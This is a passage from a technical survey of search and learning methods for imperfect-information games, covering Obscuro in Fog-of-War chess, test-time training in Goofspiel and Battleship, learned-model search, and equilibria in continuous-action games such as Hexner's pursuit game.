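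But the program would make the same correction with any other number, so player 1 always plays Tails, and player 2 can win every game by also playing Tails. Exploitability has risen from 0.04 to 1, although each change would have been an improvement on its own. The unfrozen version would adjust all 100 numbers together in this game, but it has no general safety guarantee either.

Zhang and Sandholm also tested the frozen version on small games, starting from blueprints weakened by forcing some random play. Searching at every decision reduced exploitability from 0.171 to 0.077 in four-card Goofspiel with randomly ordered prizes, from 0.181 to 0.125 in a small version of Liar's Dice, and from 0.0207 to 0.0191 in Leduc hold'em. It increased exploitability only in a 100-number version of the clue game, from 0.0013 to 0.0098. Most of these games have short chains, so they are not a demanding test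 of dropping positions. In Leduc hold'em, the shared set averages about 15.4 positions, and the search drops less than one of them.

Zhang and Sandholm proved that a program can keep the guarantee by saving each solution for future games and following its old strategy in the current one. *Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of the frozen method and proves it safe. Obscuro doesn't use this version because the extra constraints would keep its play close to the blueprint, and its only blueprint is the calculations left over from its previous move, which are often poor deep in the tree. Those calculations also don't cover the whole game, so a guarantee of being no more exploitable than this blueprint would mean little.

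### One move by Obscuro

Obscuro keeps a complete list of the positions that fit its observations, which usually has fewer than a million entries. On each turn, it updates the list and then works through these steps:

1. **Choose positions.** The program keeps the relevant parts of its previous search tree. If they contain fewer than 256 of the currently possible positions, it adds others from the list at random, each with an equal chance. At the added positions, it assumes that the opponent can see the whole board.
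2. **Compute strategies.** It runs a fast variant of CFR on the tree for both players. At the start of the subgame, it uses the max-margin rule from poker when its current strategy protects every required value, and the resolving gadget when it doesn't.
3. **Grow the tree.** It follows a line of play to the edge of the tree and adds all the positions one move further on.
4. **Evaluate the new positions.** Stockfish 14, a standard chess engine, scores each new position as if both players could see everything. The program converts these scores to a scale from −1 to 1.
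5. **Repeat steps 2 to 4 until time runs out.** One processor thread computes strategies while two others grow the tree. The tree stops growing slightly before the end, which gives the strategies time to settle.
6. **Choose a move.** The program draws from at most three moves, and often simply plays the likeliest one.

To choose a line in step 3, one player follows the current strategy while the other explores, and they swap roles each time. Half the time, the exploring player picks at random among the moves that the current strategy might play. Otherwise, that player picks the move a with the highest

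value(a) + σ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here N is the number of earlier visits to the decision, n(a) is how often the exploring player chose a, and σ(a) measures how much the estimates of a's value have varied. A move can therefore be chosen because its estimated value is high or because it has rarely been tried and so gets a large bonus. The program doesn't expand positions that neither player would play toward, because they don't affect the equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm proved that this method still finds an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game if it has unlimited time. The proof applies only to the game that the program searches, which excludes the positions it has dropped.

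Using Stockfish's scores is a theoretical weakness because, as the poker programs showed, a hidden-information position has no fixed value apart from the players' strategies. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* addresses this by letting the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game wherever the tree stops. With enough choices, the solution is part of an equilibrium of the full game. Obscuro doesn't do this, but Zhang and Sandholm argued in their 2021 paper that simple scores cause less trouble in Fog-of-War chess because they depend mainly on which pieces each side still has, which both players know.

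Stockfish's evaluation network is the only trained component, and it learned from ordinary chess. All other computation happens during play. With 5 seconds per move, the search tree grew to about 1.07 million nodes and was 10.7 moves deep on average, counting each player's moves separately. About 180,000 of those nodes came from the previous search.

### Why it randomises, but only a little

Players of Fog-of-War chess need to randomize some of their moves. The game has no cards or dice, so all the uncertainty comes from the players' choices. An opponent who could predict every move a player made would effectively see the whole board, while that player still could not.

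In one opening trap, White's queen can sometimes move to a diagonal that leads straight to Black's king, where Black can't see it. If Black ignores the threat, White takes the king and wins. If Black blocks the diagonal, White can win a pawn instead, so White does best by making the queen move only occasionally. In 10,000 games that Obscuro played against itself, ten ended within six moves by each side, all because one player had left the diagonal open. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these losses are probably consistent with optimal play.

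Obscuro randomises less than its computed strategy would. It mixes moves only when its strategy protects all the required values, and only among moves that kept a positive probability throughout the second half of the search. These restrictions matter because the program uses CFR's latest strategy, not the average, and a bad move may briefly gain probability in that strategy just as time runs out.

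### Matches and component tests

In the games against people, each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move, the most popular time limit for Fog-of-War chess on Chess.com.

| Opponent | Games | Time limit | Wins, draws, losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program | 1,000 | 5 seconds per move | 834, 33, 133 | 85.1% |
| People rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 97, 0, 3 | 97% |
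| The top-ranked player, rated 2318 | 20 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 16, 0, 4 | 80% |

The 2021 program had lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, then the highest-rated player. Obscuro's 20-game match took place over two days, so its opponent could study the first ten games overnight. The result is strong evidence that Obscuro was the better player at this speed, but 20 games are too few to measure the margin precisely. The 95% interval for its chance of winning a game is about 56% to 94%. The 100 games against weaker players exclude 17 others, for reasons including disconnections and opponents who left early or were clearly losing on purpose.

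Zhang and Sandholm also played the full program against versions with one component removed or replaced, again with 5 seconds per move.

| Change to the opponent | Games | Full program's score |
|---|---|---|
| A simple formula replaces Stockfish's evaluation | 1,000 | 81.9% |
| No limits on randomising | 1,000 | 70.2% |
| Frozen play at the boundary | 1,000 | 58.0% |
| Both players explore when the tree grows | 10,000 | 53.3% |
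| The resolving gadget weights all cases equally | 10,000 | 53.3% |

Stockfish's evaluation made the largest difference. The formula that replaced it counted only the pieces and the number of squares each player could see. Even with this crude formula, Obscuro scored 55.0% over 10,000 games against the 2021 program, which used Stockfish 13, so its better search more than made up for a much worse evaluator.

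Unfreezing the boundary gave a smaller but clear improvement. It also lets the program plan longer bluffs, because the tree can keep growing from positions that the program has ruled out but the opponent may still consider possible. In one game, White captured a piece with an undefended bishop. Black couldn't see White's queen and didn't recapture because the queen might have been guarding the bishop.

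The benefit of limiting randomness is less certain, because the versions in this test did not adapt to each other and so couldn't exploit predictable play. Yu's Pokémon program became much easier to exploit when it always chose its most likely action. Zhang and Sandholm did not report a similar test for Obscuro, and its exploitability in the full game is unknown.

Obscuro played better with more time per move, with diminishing returns. With an eighth of a second per move, it scored 56.4% against a version with a sixteenth of a second. With 16 seconds, it scored 52.3% against a version with 8. This may not apply to other programs, since Kubicek and colleagues found signs that more computation hurt a knowledge-limited method in large games.

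### What other games would need

Obscuro depends on two advantages that many games lack. A good evaluator already existed for a similar game without hidden information, and the full list of possible positions usually fits in memory. Zhang and Sandholm suggest training an evaluator where none exists. They also suggest sampling positions according to how the opponent probably played, since Obscuro treats every position on its list as equally likely when it adds new ones.

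Even one player's list can be too long. Kubíček and Lisý found the knowledge-limited approach impractical for the large games they studied, so their program searched a simplified model. In Stratego, Ataraxos samples from its belief network instead of making a list.

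## Spending compute before or during play in Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and Battleship

Processor time spent during play could instead go into more training beforehand. Ataraxos's matches against its own network don't show which use is better, because only one side had the extra time. Kubicek and colleagues gave both sides equal time in large versions of Goofspiel and Battleship. One player spent 10 or 30 seconds at each decision training on the current position, while the other used that time for further training from the start of the game. Training on the current position worked better, with a win rate above 80% in Battleship.

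In Goofspiel, each player holds cards numbered 1 to, for example, 10, and secretly bids one for each prize card. The higher bidder wins the prize's value, and neither player scores on a tie. Players learn who won but not what the opponent bid. In Battleship, players secretly place ships on a grid and take turns firing at each other's squares, learning only whether each shot hit and when a ship has sunk.

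### Training on the current position

The blueprint is a network trained with R-NaD. At each decision, the program takes its current weights and continues training, but every practice game starts from a position that could have arisen by now. One round works like this:

1. A belief network generates a possible history of the game so far.
2. The current policy plays both sides from there to the end.
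3. The program estimates from the result how much the actions were worth.
4. A small temporary network makes the opponent's gadget choice, to continue or to stop for a fixed payoff, and learns from the values of the two options.
5. The program updates the main network, multiplying the size of the update by the probability that the opponent continues.

The rounds repeat until time runs out. Poker programs built the gadget game as a tree that covered every possible hand. Here the gadget is a two-way choice at the start of each practice game, so the program never has to list the possible positions. If an opponent holding the private information in the sampled history would rather stop, the probability of continuing is close to zero and that practice game hardly changes the policy.

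The safety theorem holds only if the stopping payoff is what a best response would earn against the blueprint. Kubicek and colleagues instead used the critic's estimate of what the opponent earns when both sides follow the blueprint. This is less cautious and has worked better in some earlier programs, but the theorem no longer strictly applies. They avoided the max-margin gadget because its opponent chooses among all the possible private situations at once, and in a large game the program has no count of them.

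The belief network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It uses the available information to generate a sequence of actions and chance events, one at a time, that leads to a possible position. It learns from self-play games. For the gadget version, training must not depend on the opponent having followed the blueprint, since the gadget leaves that choice open. Each training example is therefore weighted by one divided by the probability that the opponent's policy would have played the opponent's actions in that history, so an example with a probability of one in ten counts ten times.

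Changing the policy at one move changes which positions are likely at the next. The program therefore trains the belief network alongside the policy during the game, and starts each decision with the weights from the previous one. After each game, it resets everything to the blueprint. In early experiments without this reset, training on one position affected others through the shared weights and made the program weaker overall.

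All of this requires restarting a simulator from the current position, which *Safe Test-Time Reinforcement learning for Imperfect Information Games* warns may not always be feasible.

### How far a fixed magnet lets the strategy move

Kubicek and colleagues also tested unsafe solving, which leaves out the gadget. In R-NaD, the magnet normally follows the new policy, but keeping it at the blueprint offers some protection.

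Let e be the combined exploitability of the two players' blueprint strategies, w the weight on the magnet penalty and M the largest payoff in the game. Suppose both players retrain until they reach the equilibrium of the game with penalties. Kubicek and colleagues proved that:

- the total KL divergence of the two new strategies from the blueprint is at most e/w;
- the combined exploitability of the new strategies is at most e + M√(4e/w).

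The first bound follows from what each player could do by going back to the blueprint. Let m₁ and m₂ be the blueprint strategies, p₁ and p₂ the new ones, D₁ and D₂ their divergences from the blueprint, and u player 1's expected payoff. A player who went back would no longer pay a penalty. Since neither player gains by doing so, the benefit of having moved must at least cover the penalty:

wD₁ ≤ u(p₁, p₂) − u(m₁, p₂)

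wD₂ ≤ u(p₁, m₂) − u(p₁, p₂)

Adding these gives w(D₁ + D₂) ≤ u(p₁, m₂) − u(m₁, p₂). The right-hand side is at most e, because p₁ can't earn more against m₂ than a best response would, and p₂ can't hold m₁ to less than a best response would. The second bound holds because a small divergence allows only a small change in probabilities, and that change can alter the expected payoff by at most its size times M.

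The second bound can be very loose. Suppose both players in the biased pennies game have a blueprint that plays Heads 66% of the time, slightly less than the equilibrium's two thirds. Player 1 could earn 0.68 by always playing Tails, and player 2 could hold player 1 to 0.66 by always playing Heads, so e = 0.02. With w = 0.2, the value in the experiments, the divergence is at most 0.1 and the combined exploitability is at most 0.02 + 2√0.4, or about 1.28. The highest possible combined exploitability in this game is 2. Solving the game with penalties gives 66.4% Heads for player 1 and 66.8% for player 2, with a combined exploitability of about 0.004, which is lower than the blueprint's 0.02 and hundreds of times lower than the bound.

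The second bound also assumes that the players retrain on the whole game, so it doesn't cover a strategy assembled from separately solved subgames. For example, suppose player 2 has already covered the coin, and player 1 trusts the blueprint's belief that it shows Heads with probability 0.66. Calling Heads then earns 0.66 and calling Tails earns 0.68. With the fixed magnet, player 1 settles on calling Heads 63.7% of the time, which raises player 1's exploitability from 0.007 to 0.029. If the magnet followed the policy, player 1 would end up always calling Tails, with an exploitability of 2/3.

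In a longer game, losses like this can add up over many decisions. Kubicek and colleagues argue that a near-optimal blueprint usually leaves little to gain in any one subgame, so the penalty keeps the changes small. Like the earlier guarantees for R-NaD, the bounds don't apply directly to a neural policy. The limit on the change holds however long the program trains, not just for a single step, which is an advantage over the update-equivalence search of Sokota and colleagues. The limit on divergence also applies to knowledge-limited solving, where a gadget needs extra constraints to be safe.

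Experiments with the pennies game and rock-paper-scissors, using blueprints with an exploitability below 0.02, followed the same pattern. Unsafe solving stayed near the equilibrium with a fixed magnet but drifted towards an exploitable best response with a moving one. With the gadget, exploitability rose at first because the temporary network started with random weights and had to learn when to stop. It then settled slightly above the blueprint's level. Kubicek and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to errors in the critic's stopping payoff.

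### Weak and strong blueprints in small games

To measure exploitability exactly, Kubicek and colleagues used five-card Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em, and Battleship on a 2 × 2 grid with one two-square ship. They took three blueprints for each game, from near the beginning, the middle and the end of one training run. They had the program retrain for 2, 5 or 10 seconds at every decision in the game, then combined the results into one complete strategy.

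The experiments compared the gadget, two forms of unsafe solving, and Ataraxos's single update. One form of unsafe solving started from all positions consistent with the public information, and the other only from those consistent with the player's own information. The single-update method used its extra time to sample more games.

All four methods improved highly exploitable blueprints, and the gadget improved them most. This was unexpected because unsafe solving often does better when the subgame is solved with CFR. Kubíček and colleagues had found that unsafe solving worked well from poor blueprints and got worse as the blueprints improved. One likely reason for the reversal is that the fixed magnet, which applied only to unsafe solving, kept the strategy close to a bad blueprint. R-NaD also tends to give every action some probability, including the opponent's choice to continue, which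 helps avoid gadget solutions that are safe but play badly.

The results for partly trained blueprints matter most in practice, because training in a large game usually stops long before it converges. The gadget substantially improved the weaker blueprints, but it seemed to make the strongest ones in Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em slightly more exploitable, even with the longest training time. Kubicek and colleagues suggest that the program may not have had time to reach an equilibrium in the early subgames, and that errors there carry over into later ones. They also suggest that noise from the critic, the belief network and the sampled games does more harm when the blueprint has few mistakes left to correct.

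The gadget's reweighting does not fully explain the inaccurate beliefs. When the researchers compared the belief networks' probabilities with the true ones, the gadget version was sometimes more accurate, mainly with strong blueprints in Goofspiel. They think this is because multiplying in the opponent's probabilities makes many histories extremely unlikely, and so hard to learn from samples.

### Equal time in large games

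The large games were ten-card Goofspiel and Battleship on 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 grids. Each blueprint had trained for 72 hours on a GPU. The program and its opponent always came from different training runs, so training during play couldn't exploit knowledge of the opponent's exact strategy.

The single update improved on the blueprint less than the gadget and both forms of unsafe solving did, and it helped only marginally in Battleship. Unsafe solving often beat the gadget here, despite having no safety guarantee. Multiplying the gadget's updates by the probability of continuing makes them smaller, so the gadget may have learned more slowly. The methods that started from public information improved with more time, while the one that started from the player's own information seemed to get worse.

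These results are less precise than those from the small games. Each comparison used between about 300 and 1,500 games, and a win rate of 80% over 300 games has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Winning matches also doesn't show that the strategy is harder to exploit. On the 7 × 7 grid, Kubicek and colleagues also tested the methods against a random opponent and a scripted one that fired in a checkerboard pattern and then finished off any ship it hit. The gadget and both forms of unsafe solving again did clearly better than the blueprint, but none of the three was clearly best.

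The equal time covers only computation during play. A player fires at most 49 shots on the smaller Battleship grid, so even at 30 seconds per decision the extra training takes less than half an hour per game. That adds little to 72 hours of training for the whole game, but it can make a large difference to play in a single position. The program that trained on the position also had a belief network, and the researchers' computing total allows another 72 hours for each type of network. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the blueprint would have performed with that preparation time too.

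Battleship also leaves an unusual amount of room for improvement. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) describes a late position on a 5 × 5 grid where only five squares are worth firing at. After three days of training, an R-NaD policy chose one of them less than 45% of the time.

Their program, SePoT, corrected such mistakes by running CFR with a gadget whenever the public information allowed few enough histories to list, and otherwise followed the network. With a limit of 100,000 histories, its average result against R-NaD was 0.835 on the 5 × 5 grid and 0.421 on the 7 × 7 grid (a win counts 1 and a loss −1), equivalent to winning about 92% and 71% of games. In 13-card Goofspiel with prizes in descending order, the average was only 0.035, because most subgames were too large to search.

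Changing the network is sometimes a better way to improve a program than adding more search. In *Field-Time Transformers*, Fan and Farina (2026) used a network that keeps a separate history for each part of the game, such as each card rank or each square of a board. In two-player Hanabi, it played perfect games 85% of the time, compared with 73% for a conventional recurrent network that used about the same computation per move and had over ten times as many parameters.

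The new network also beat other programs that searched, without searching itself. In dou dizhu, it won by 0.19 points per deal against Ataraxos with search. In Fog-of-War chess, it scored 59.6% against a reimplementation of Obscuro's search with a million-node tree. The two sides did not have equal computing time, but the results show that a better network can more than make up for not searching.

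### Look-ahead without the rules

LAMIR, which Kubíček and Lisý presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, doesn't need the game's rules during play. It still needs a simulator for training, where it learns three functions:

- one turns everything a player knows into a list of numbers;
- one takes both players' lists and their next actions, and predicts the new lists, the reward and whether the game has ended;
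- one predicts which actions are legal.

Training starts from a point in a simulated game, gives the model the actions that followed, and adjusts it to reduce the differences between its predictions and what happened. The model needs both players' actions as input. *NashDreamer* explains that a model trained from only one player's view can't separate the rules of the game from the opponent's habits, so it may become wrong when the opponent changes strategy.

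LAMIR also learns to group private situations so that each player has at most L groups for any public information. One version groups situations with similar legal actions, and another also compares what the R-NaD policy would do in them. During play, LAMIR uses the learned model to build a tree one move deep. At the edge of the tree, each player chooses one of ten variations on the trained strategy for the rest of the game, and a network estimates the value of each pair of choices. LAMIR then runs 1,000 rounds of CFR, using a gadget based on its previous search.

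The large tests used L = 20. In 15-card Goofspiel, the tree therefore has at most 20 × 20 pairs of private situations, 15 × 15 pairs of bids and 10 × 10 pairs of continuations, or 9 million endings. This limit stays the same however many real positions fit the public information. Kubíček and Lisý reported these win rates against R-NaD:

| Basis for grouping | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
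| Legal actions | 54.5% | 60.7% | 80.5% |
| Legal actions and trained strategy | 61.6% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Both programs had trained on 3 million games, but only LAMIR had time to compute during play, so this was not an equal-time comparison. The margins of error are below 0.4 percentage points, about what one would expect from 100,000 games. They don't account for differences between training runs, and each version of LAMIR had only three runs. The 80.5% result is therefore weak evidence that legal actions are the better basis for grouping. In tests on smaller versions of Goofspiel, legal actions alone didn't provide enough information for a good grouping.

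In five-card Goofspiel, a player has at most 30 private situations for any given public information. When L was 30 and the grouping used the players' past actions, LAMIR learned to keep all these situations separate. Its strategy was less exploitable than R-NaD's, and most of the remaining error came from mispredicted rewards. Oshi-Zumo, another bidding game, has up to 625 private situations, but five groups were enough.

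LAMIR has no way to represent chance events, so Kubíček and Lisý had to supply the rules for dealing cards when they tested it in Leduc hold'em. It outperformed R-NaD when the six private situations were sorted into five groups, but did worse with fewer groups. *NashDreamer* uses a learned model for training instead of for search during play, and its model can represent chance. In Leduc hold'em with the default settings, however, the model couldn't properly distinguish the possible deals, and the program learned less well than it did without a model. Even a tuned version sometimes dealt the same card to both players.

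The learned model was more useful in other games. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, *NashDreamer* reached R-NaD's final exploitability with about a quarter as much real play. In 13-card Goofspiel with randomly ordered prizes, its approximate combined exploitability was 0.17, compared with 0.36 for R-NaD after the same amount of training, although the results varied considerably between runs.

Grouping private situations doesn't reduce the number of actions. LAMIR's one-move tree includes every pair of actions, so giving each player ten times as many actions would make the tree a hundred times larger. Kubíček and Lisý therefore list large and continuous action spaces, such as the choice of bet size in poker, among the problems LAMIR leaves unsolved.

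## Continuous actions in Hexner's game and football

All the programs described so far choose each action from a finite list, but a football player can accelerate in any direction and with any strength up to a limit. Putting these possibilities on a grid makes the game tree enormous. This problem can be avoided in games where the only secret is one player's goal, because an equilibrium strategy then needs only a few well-chosen actions at each decision. Ghimire and colleagues used this result to solve a model of an American football play with 22 players.

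### Why trained methods use a list of actions

Most equilibrium methods compute a separate value for each action, such as a regret in CFR or a probability in a policy network, so continuous actions are harder for them to handle than continuous states. A neural network can take any numbers as input, so a trained policy can handle continuous positions as long as the number of moves is finite.

Continuous actions can be divided into a grid, but the number of paths through the game then grows exponentially with the number of steps. If both players choose from U actions at each of K steps, there are U^(2K) paths. Suppose two drones each accelerate in two dimensions, with ten possible values per dimension. Each drone has 100 actions, so a ten-step game has 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, paths. Doubling the number of values per dimension raises this to about 10⁵².

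Learning algorithms don't visit every path, but the computation they need still grows with the size of the grid. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2025) compares the standard bounds on how many rounds of learning it takes to get within ε of equilibrium. CFR's bound grows in proportion to U/ε². The bound for MMD and its relatives grows only with the logarithm of U, but it applies to a regularized equilibrium. The work in a full round also grows with the grid, because the algorithm has to evaluate every action.

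A coarse grid needs less computation but may leave out the best action. Poker programs can use just a few bet sizes because a slightly larger bet usually has a similar effect, but in a physical game, a small error in direction can grow into a large error in position. Grids also become impractical when an action has many dimensions, since ten values per dimension give a million actions in six dimensions.

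Best responses are harder to compute too. A program has to solve an optimization problem at each decision instead of comparing a few options, and there are infinitely many histories to consider. This affects both the methods that train on best responses and the measurement of exploitability.

### Learners with continuous actions

Some learners produce continuous actions directly. PPO, for example, can output the centre and width of a bell curve and draw an action from it. This works badly if a player should sometimes go far left and sometimes far right, because a single bell curve has its peak somewhere in between. A more flexible policy network takes a random number as an extra input and can learn to turn low numbers into one action and high numbers into another.

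Martin and Sandholm (2024), in *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient*, train such networks with a method called JPSPG. It doesn't need to know how the payoff depends on the actions, only what the players earned. One step works like this:

1. The program adds random noise to the parameters of every player's network at once.
2. The players play the game with these altered networks.
3. The program multiplies each player's payoff by that player's noise and divides by the size of the noise.
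4. It averages the results over many trials and moves each network's parameters in the direction this gives.

If a change in a player's parameters tends to raise that player's payoff, the average points towards the change. The other players' noise makes individual results less reliable but cancels out over many trials. In the biased pennies game, where player 1 plays Heads with probability x and player 2 with probability y, the average for player 1 is exactly 3y − 2, the slope of the payoff. (This ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on the probabilities.)

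The example also shows that JPSPG doesn't guarantee convergence. Following these slopes is the plain self-play that spirals away from equilibrium, even when the slope estimates are accurate. Whether it converges depends on the game and on how the program uses the estimates. Martin and Sandholm mention alternatives to the simple update, such as predicting the next slope from the last one, but the known guarantees cover only special classes of games and not neural policies in general.

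JPSPG's main advantage is speed when there are many players. Earlier versions changed one player's network at a time, so 20 players required 20 evaluations of the game instead of one. In auctions with 10 or 20 bidders, and in a 20-player Goofspiel where players could bid any part of a budget, JPSPG reached low exploitability in about the same number of training rounds but much less time. In a two-player game, it would save at most half the evaluations. Martin and Sandholm estimated exploitability by training approximate best responses, so the true figures may be higher.

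*ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) trains strategies using approximate best responses. One network learns to find profitable deviations from the current strategies, while the strategies are updated to make those deviations less profitable. Because the network takes the current strategies as input, it can adjust as they change without relearning each response. A second version keeps ten candidate responses per player. Both versions outperformed earlier methods in a range of continuous games. However, a strategy can seem less exploitable than it is if the program never finds the best deviation. *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (2024) describes another learning method for continuous actions, which smooths the payoffs in games where a tiny change in action can make them jump.

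These methods are more general than the football solver because they don't need a particular pattern of hidden information. The football solver's stronger assumptions make its problem much smaller.

### Hexner's game

In 1979, G. Hexner described a game in which two players move continuously and only player 1 knows which of several places is the target. Player 1 wants to finish closer to the target than player 2 does. Moving towards it early saves effort but shows player 2 where to go. This is a differential game, meaning that the players' actions control how fast the game's state changes.

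A one-dimensional version is simple enough to solve by hand. Both players start at 0, and the target θ is at 1 or −1 with equal probability. They move for one unit of time at velocities u and v and finish at x₁ and x₂. Player 1 tries to minimize

J = ∫₀¹ (0.1u² − 0.4v²) dt + (x₁ − θ)² − (x₂ − θ)²,

and player 2 tries to maximize it. Unlike in the earlier games, J is a cost to player 1, so lower numbers are better for player 1. Each player pays for effort and for finishing far from the target, but moving is four times as expensive for player 2.

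Until player 1 reveals the target, both players do best by staying at 0, halfway between the two possible targets. If player 1 reveals it with s units of time left, both head towards it at constant speed. The lowest total of effort and final distance is 0.1/(0.1 + s) for player 1 and 0.4/(0.4 + s) for player 2. J is the difference between these two totals.

| Time of reveal | Player 1's total | Player 2's total | J |
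|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.286 | −0.195 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.444 | −0.278 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.667 | −0.333 |
| 0.95 | 0.667 | 0.889 | −0.222 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The best time for player 1 to reveal the target is 0.8, when the remaining time is √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.2. Before then, delay hurts player 2 more than player 1, because player 2 needs the time more, but afterwards it hurts player 1 more. If the two effort costs were swapped, revealing the target at any time would help player 2 more than player 1, so player 1 would keep it hidden until the end.

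In Hexner's general solution, player 1 also acts as if the target were at its average position until a critical time and then heads for the real one, while player 2 follows the target it infers from player 1's movements. The solution depends on linear dynamics and quadratic costs, so it doesn't extend to every game with a hidden target.

Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* how an additional rule can change the strategy. In their two-dimensional version, a simplified one-on-one football matchup, player 1 must also avoid being caught. Without this rule, player 1 would hide the target until time 0.4. That plan would let player 2 catch player 1, so player 1 instead moves around player 2 and sometimes randomizes. In their simulations, player 1 tended to hide the target longer when starting about equally far from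 both possible targets.

### Why a few actions are enough

Suppose player 1 has one of I possible types, each with its own payoffs. In Hexner's game, the type is the location of the target. Player 2 knows the probability of each type and updates this belief p after seeing player 1 act. Ghimire and colleagues prove that, at each decision, player 1 needs at most I different actions and player 2 needs at most I + 1, even if each player has infinitely many to choose from.

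The argument starts at the end of the game and works backwards. Let V be the value of the game at the next time step and W(p) the lowest cost player 1 can guarantee now if every type takes the same action:

W(p) = min over u of max over v of [expected cost during this step + V(next state, p)].

The belief stays at p here because the action says nothing about the type. Player 1 can also let different types act differently. If action k moves the belief to pᵏ and player 1 uses it with overall probability λₖ, the expected cost is

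λ₁W(p¹) + … + λₙW(pⁿ), where λ₁p¹ + … + λₙpⁿ = p.

The second equation follows from Bayes' rule, which requires the average of the possible new beliefs to equal the old one, although a given action can raise or lower player 2's estimate. The game's current value is the lowest cost player 1 can achieve by splitting the belief in this way. Geometrically, this replaces the graph of W with its lower convex hull, the shape of a string stretched tightly underneath the graph.

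With two types, the belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and W is a curve. Each point on the string either touches the curve or lies on a straight section between two points that do. Player 1 therefore needs one action in the first case and two in the second. A finer choice of actions may change the curve, but player 1 still never needs more than two points. With three types, the belief lies in a triangle, and the straight sections become flat surfaces on which player 1 needs up to three corners. In general, with I types, the belief has I − 1 dimensions and player 1 needs at most I points.

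In the one-dimensional Hexner game with 0.2 units of time left and both players at 0, hiding the target until the end costs

W(p) = −⅓(2p − 1)²,

where p is the probability that the target is at 1. At p = ½, this is 0. The curve bends downwards at both ends, to −⅓ at p = 0 and p = 1, so the string is a flat line at −⅓. Player 1 should therefore reveal the target by moving right if it is at 1 and left if it is at −1. This uses two actions out of a continuous range of velocities and lowers the cost from 0 to −⅓.

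The same calculation explains why player 1 waits. At the start of the game, hiding the target until time 0.8 gives a cost of about −0.333 + 0.139(2p − 1)². This curve bends upwards, so the string follows it all the way and player 1 gains nothing by splitting the belief. At p = ½, revealing the target immediately would raise the cost from −0.333 to −0.195, as in the table.

Player 1 sometimes does better by revealing only part of the information. Suppose player 1 has type A with probability 0.4 and type B with probability 0.6, and must announce a number c, either 0.2 or 0.8. Player 2 then chooses a stake v and receives 2v(1 − c) − v² from type A or −2vc − v² from type B. If player 2 thinks the probability of type A is p, the best stake is p − c, which earns (p − c)² on average. Player 1 would therefore lose (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04 on average by always announcing 0.2, and 0.16 by always announcing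 0.8.

Player 1 can reduce the cost to zero by making player 2's belief match the announcement. This means splitting 0.4 into 0.2, with overall probability ⅔, and 0.8, with probability ⅓. A player of type i should choose action k with probability

λₖ × pᵏ(i) / p(i),

where p(i) and pᵏ(i) are the probabilities of type i before and after the action. Type A therefore announces 0.2 with probability ⅔ × 0.2/0.4 = ⅓, and type B does so with probability ⅔ × 0.8/0.6 = 8/9. Both types randomize, and player 2 learns something from each announcement but never knows the type for certain.

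Player 2 can't use this calculation directly, because the best reply depends on a type that player 2 doesn't know. Player 2 instead uses a second, "dual" game and tracks, for each type, the cost that type could achieve. DeepStack similarly stores how much each opposing hand may earn. The tracked costs form a space of I dimensions, compared with I − 1 for the belief, so the same geometric argument gives player 2 at most I + 1 actions.

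The dual game also lets a solver compute the two players' strategies separately. For player 1's strategy, the solver can consider a single best reply by player 2 to each action, which leaves Iᴷ paths instead of U^(2K). For player 2's strategy, there are (I + 1)ᴷ paths. In a four-step game with two types, player 1's strategy has 16 paths and player 2's has 81. A grid of nine actions per player would have 9⁸ paths, or about 43 million.

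### What the theorem assumes

The result applies only if:

- the game is zero-sum and has two sides;
- one of a finite number of types is drawn at the start and never changes;
- only player 1 knows the type, and both players know the probabilities;
- both players see the complete state and each other's actions, and remember them;
- the state changes deterministically and without sudden jumps in speed when the position changes slightly;
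- costs are bounded and change smoothly enough, and the possible actions lie within limits;
- Isaacs' condition holds.

Isaacs' condition means that, at any instant, neither player gains by seeing the other's current action before choosing. Hexner's game meets it because each player's velocity affects only that player's own movement and effort. The pennies game doesn't, since player 1 would earn 0 if player 1 had to show a coin first, but at least 1 if player 2 had to go first. When the condition holds, a game with no hidden type has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, so any need to randomize comes from the hidden type.

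These assumptions leave out most of the other games in this field. Stratego and Fog-of-War chess hide information from both players, and a drone with a camera doesn't see the whole state. The assumptions are much more reasonable in a physical contest where the opponent is in plain view and only their intention is unknown. The proof also relies on very short time steps, while a practical solver has to use a limited number of them.

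### From splitting beliefs to a solver

The 2024 paper computed the convex hull by sampling 5,000 positions for each of ten time steps and evaluating W at 101 beliefs between 0 and 1. The program then found the lower hull and trained a neural network to predict it. This is practical with two types, but the number of beliefs needed grows quickly with more types. Player 2's dual problem had an extra dimension and produced larger errors.

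The 2025 workshop paper introduced CAMS (continuous-action mixed-strategy solver), which searches for the split directly. At a sampled position and belief, it chooses I actions for player 1 and the probability that each type uses each action. For two types and two-dimensional acceleration, that means choosing four numbers for the actions and two independent probabilities. The solver adjusts these by gradient steps to lower the cost while adjusting player 2's replies to raise it. Working backwards from the last time step, it solves this problem at many sampled positions and trains a value network on the results. A similar procedure finds player 2's strategy in the dual game.

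The smaller problem is less convenient mathematically. On a grid, the expected payoff of one decision is linear in each player's probabilities, and CFR's guarantee depends on this. CAMS also changes the actions themselves, so its search can stop at a solution that small adjustments don't improve but a very different choice would. The theorem guarantees that a good strategy with few actions exists, but not that the optimizer will find it.

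The football paper also used the same structure in model-free reinforcement learning, where the program learns from simulated games without working through the equations of motion, and in model predictive control, a planning method that uses those equations to optimize several steps ahead.

### Tests on Hexner's game

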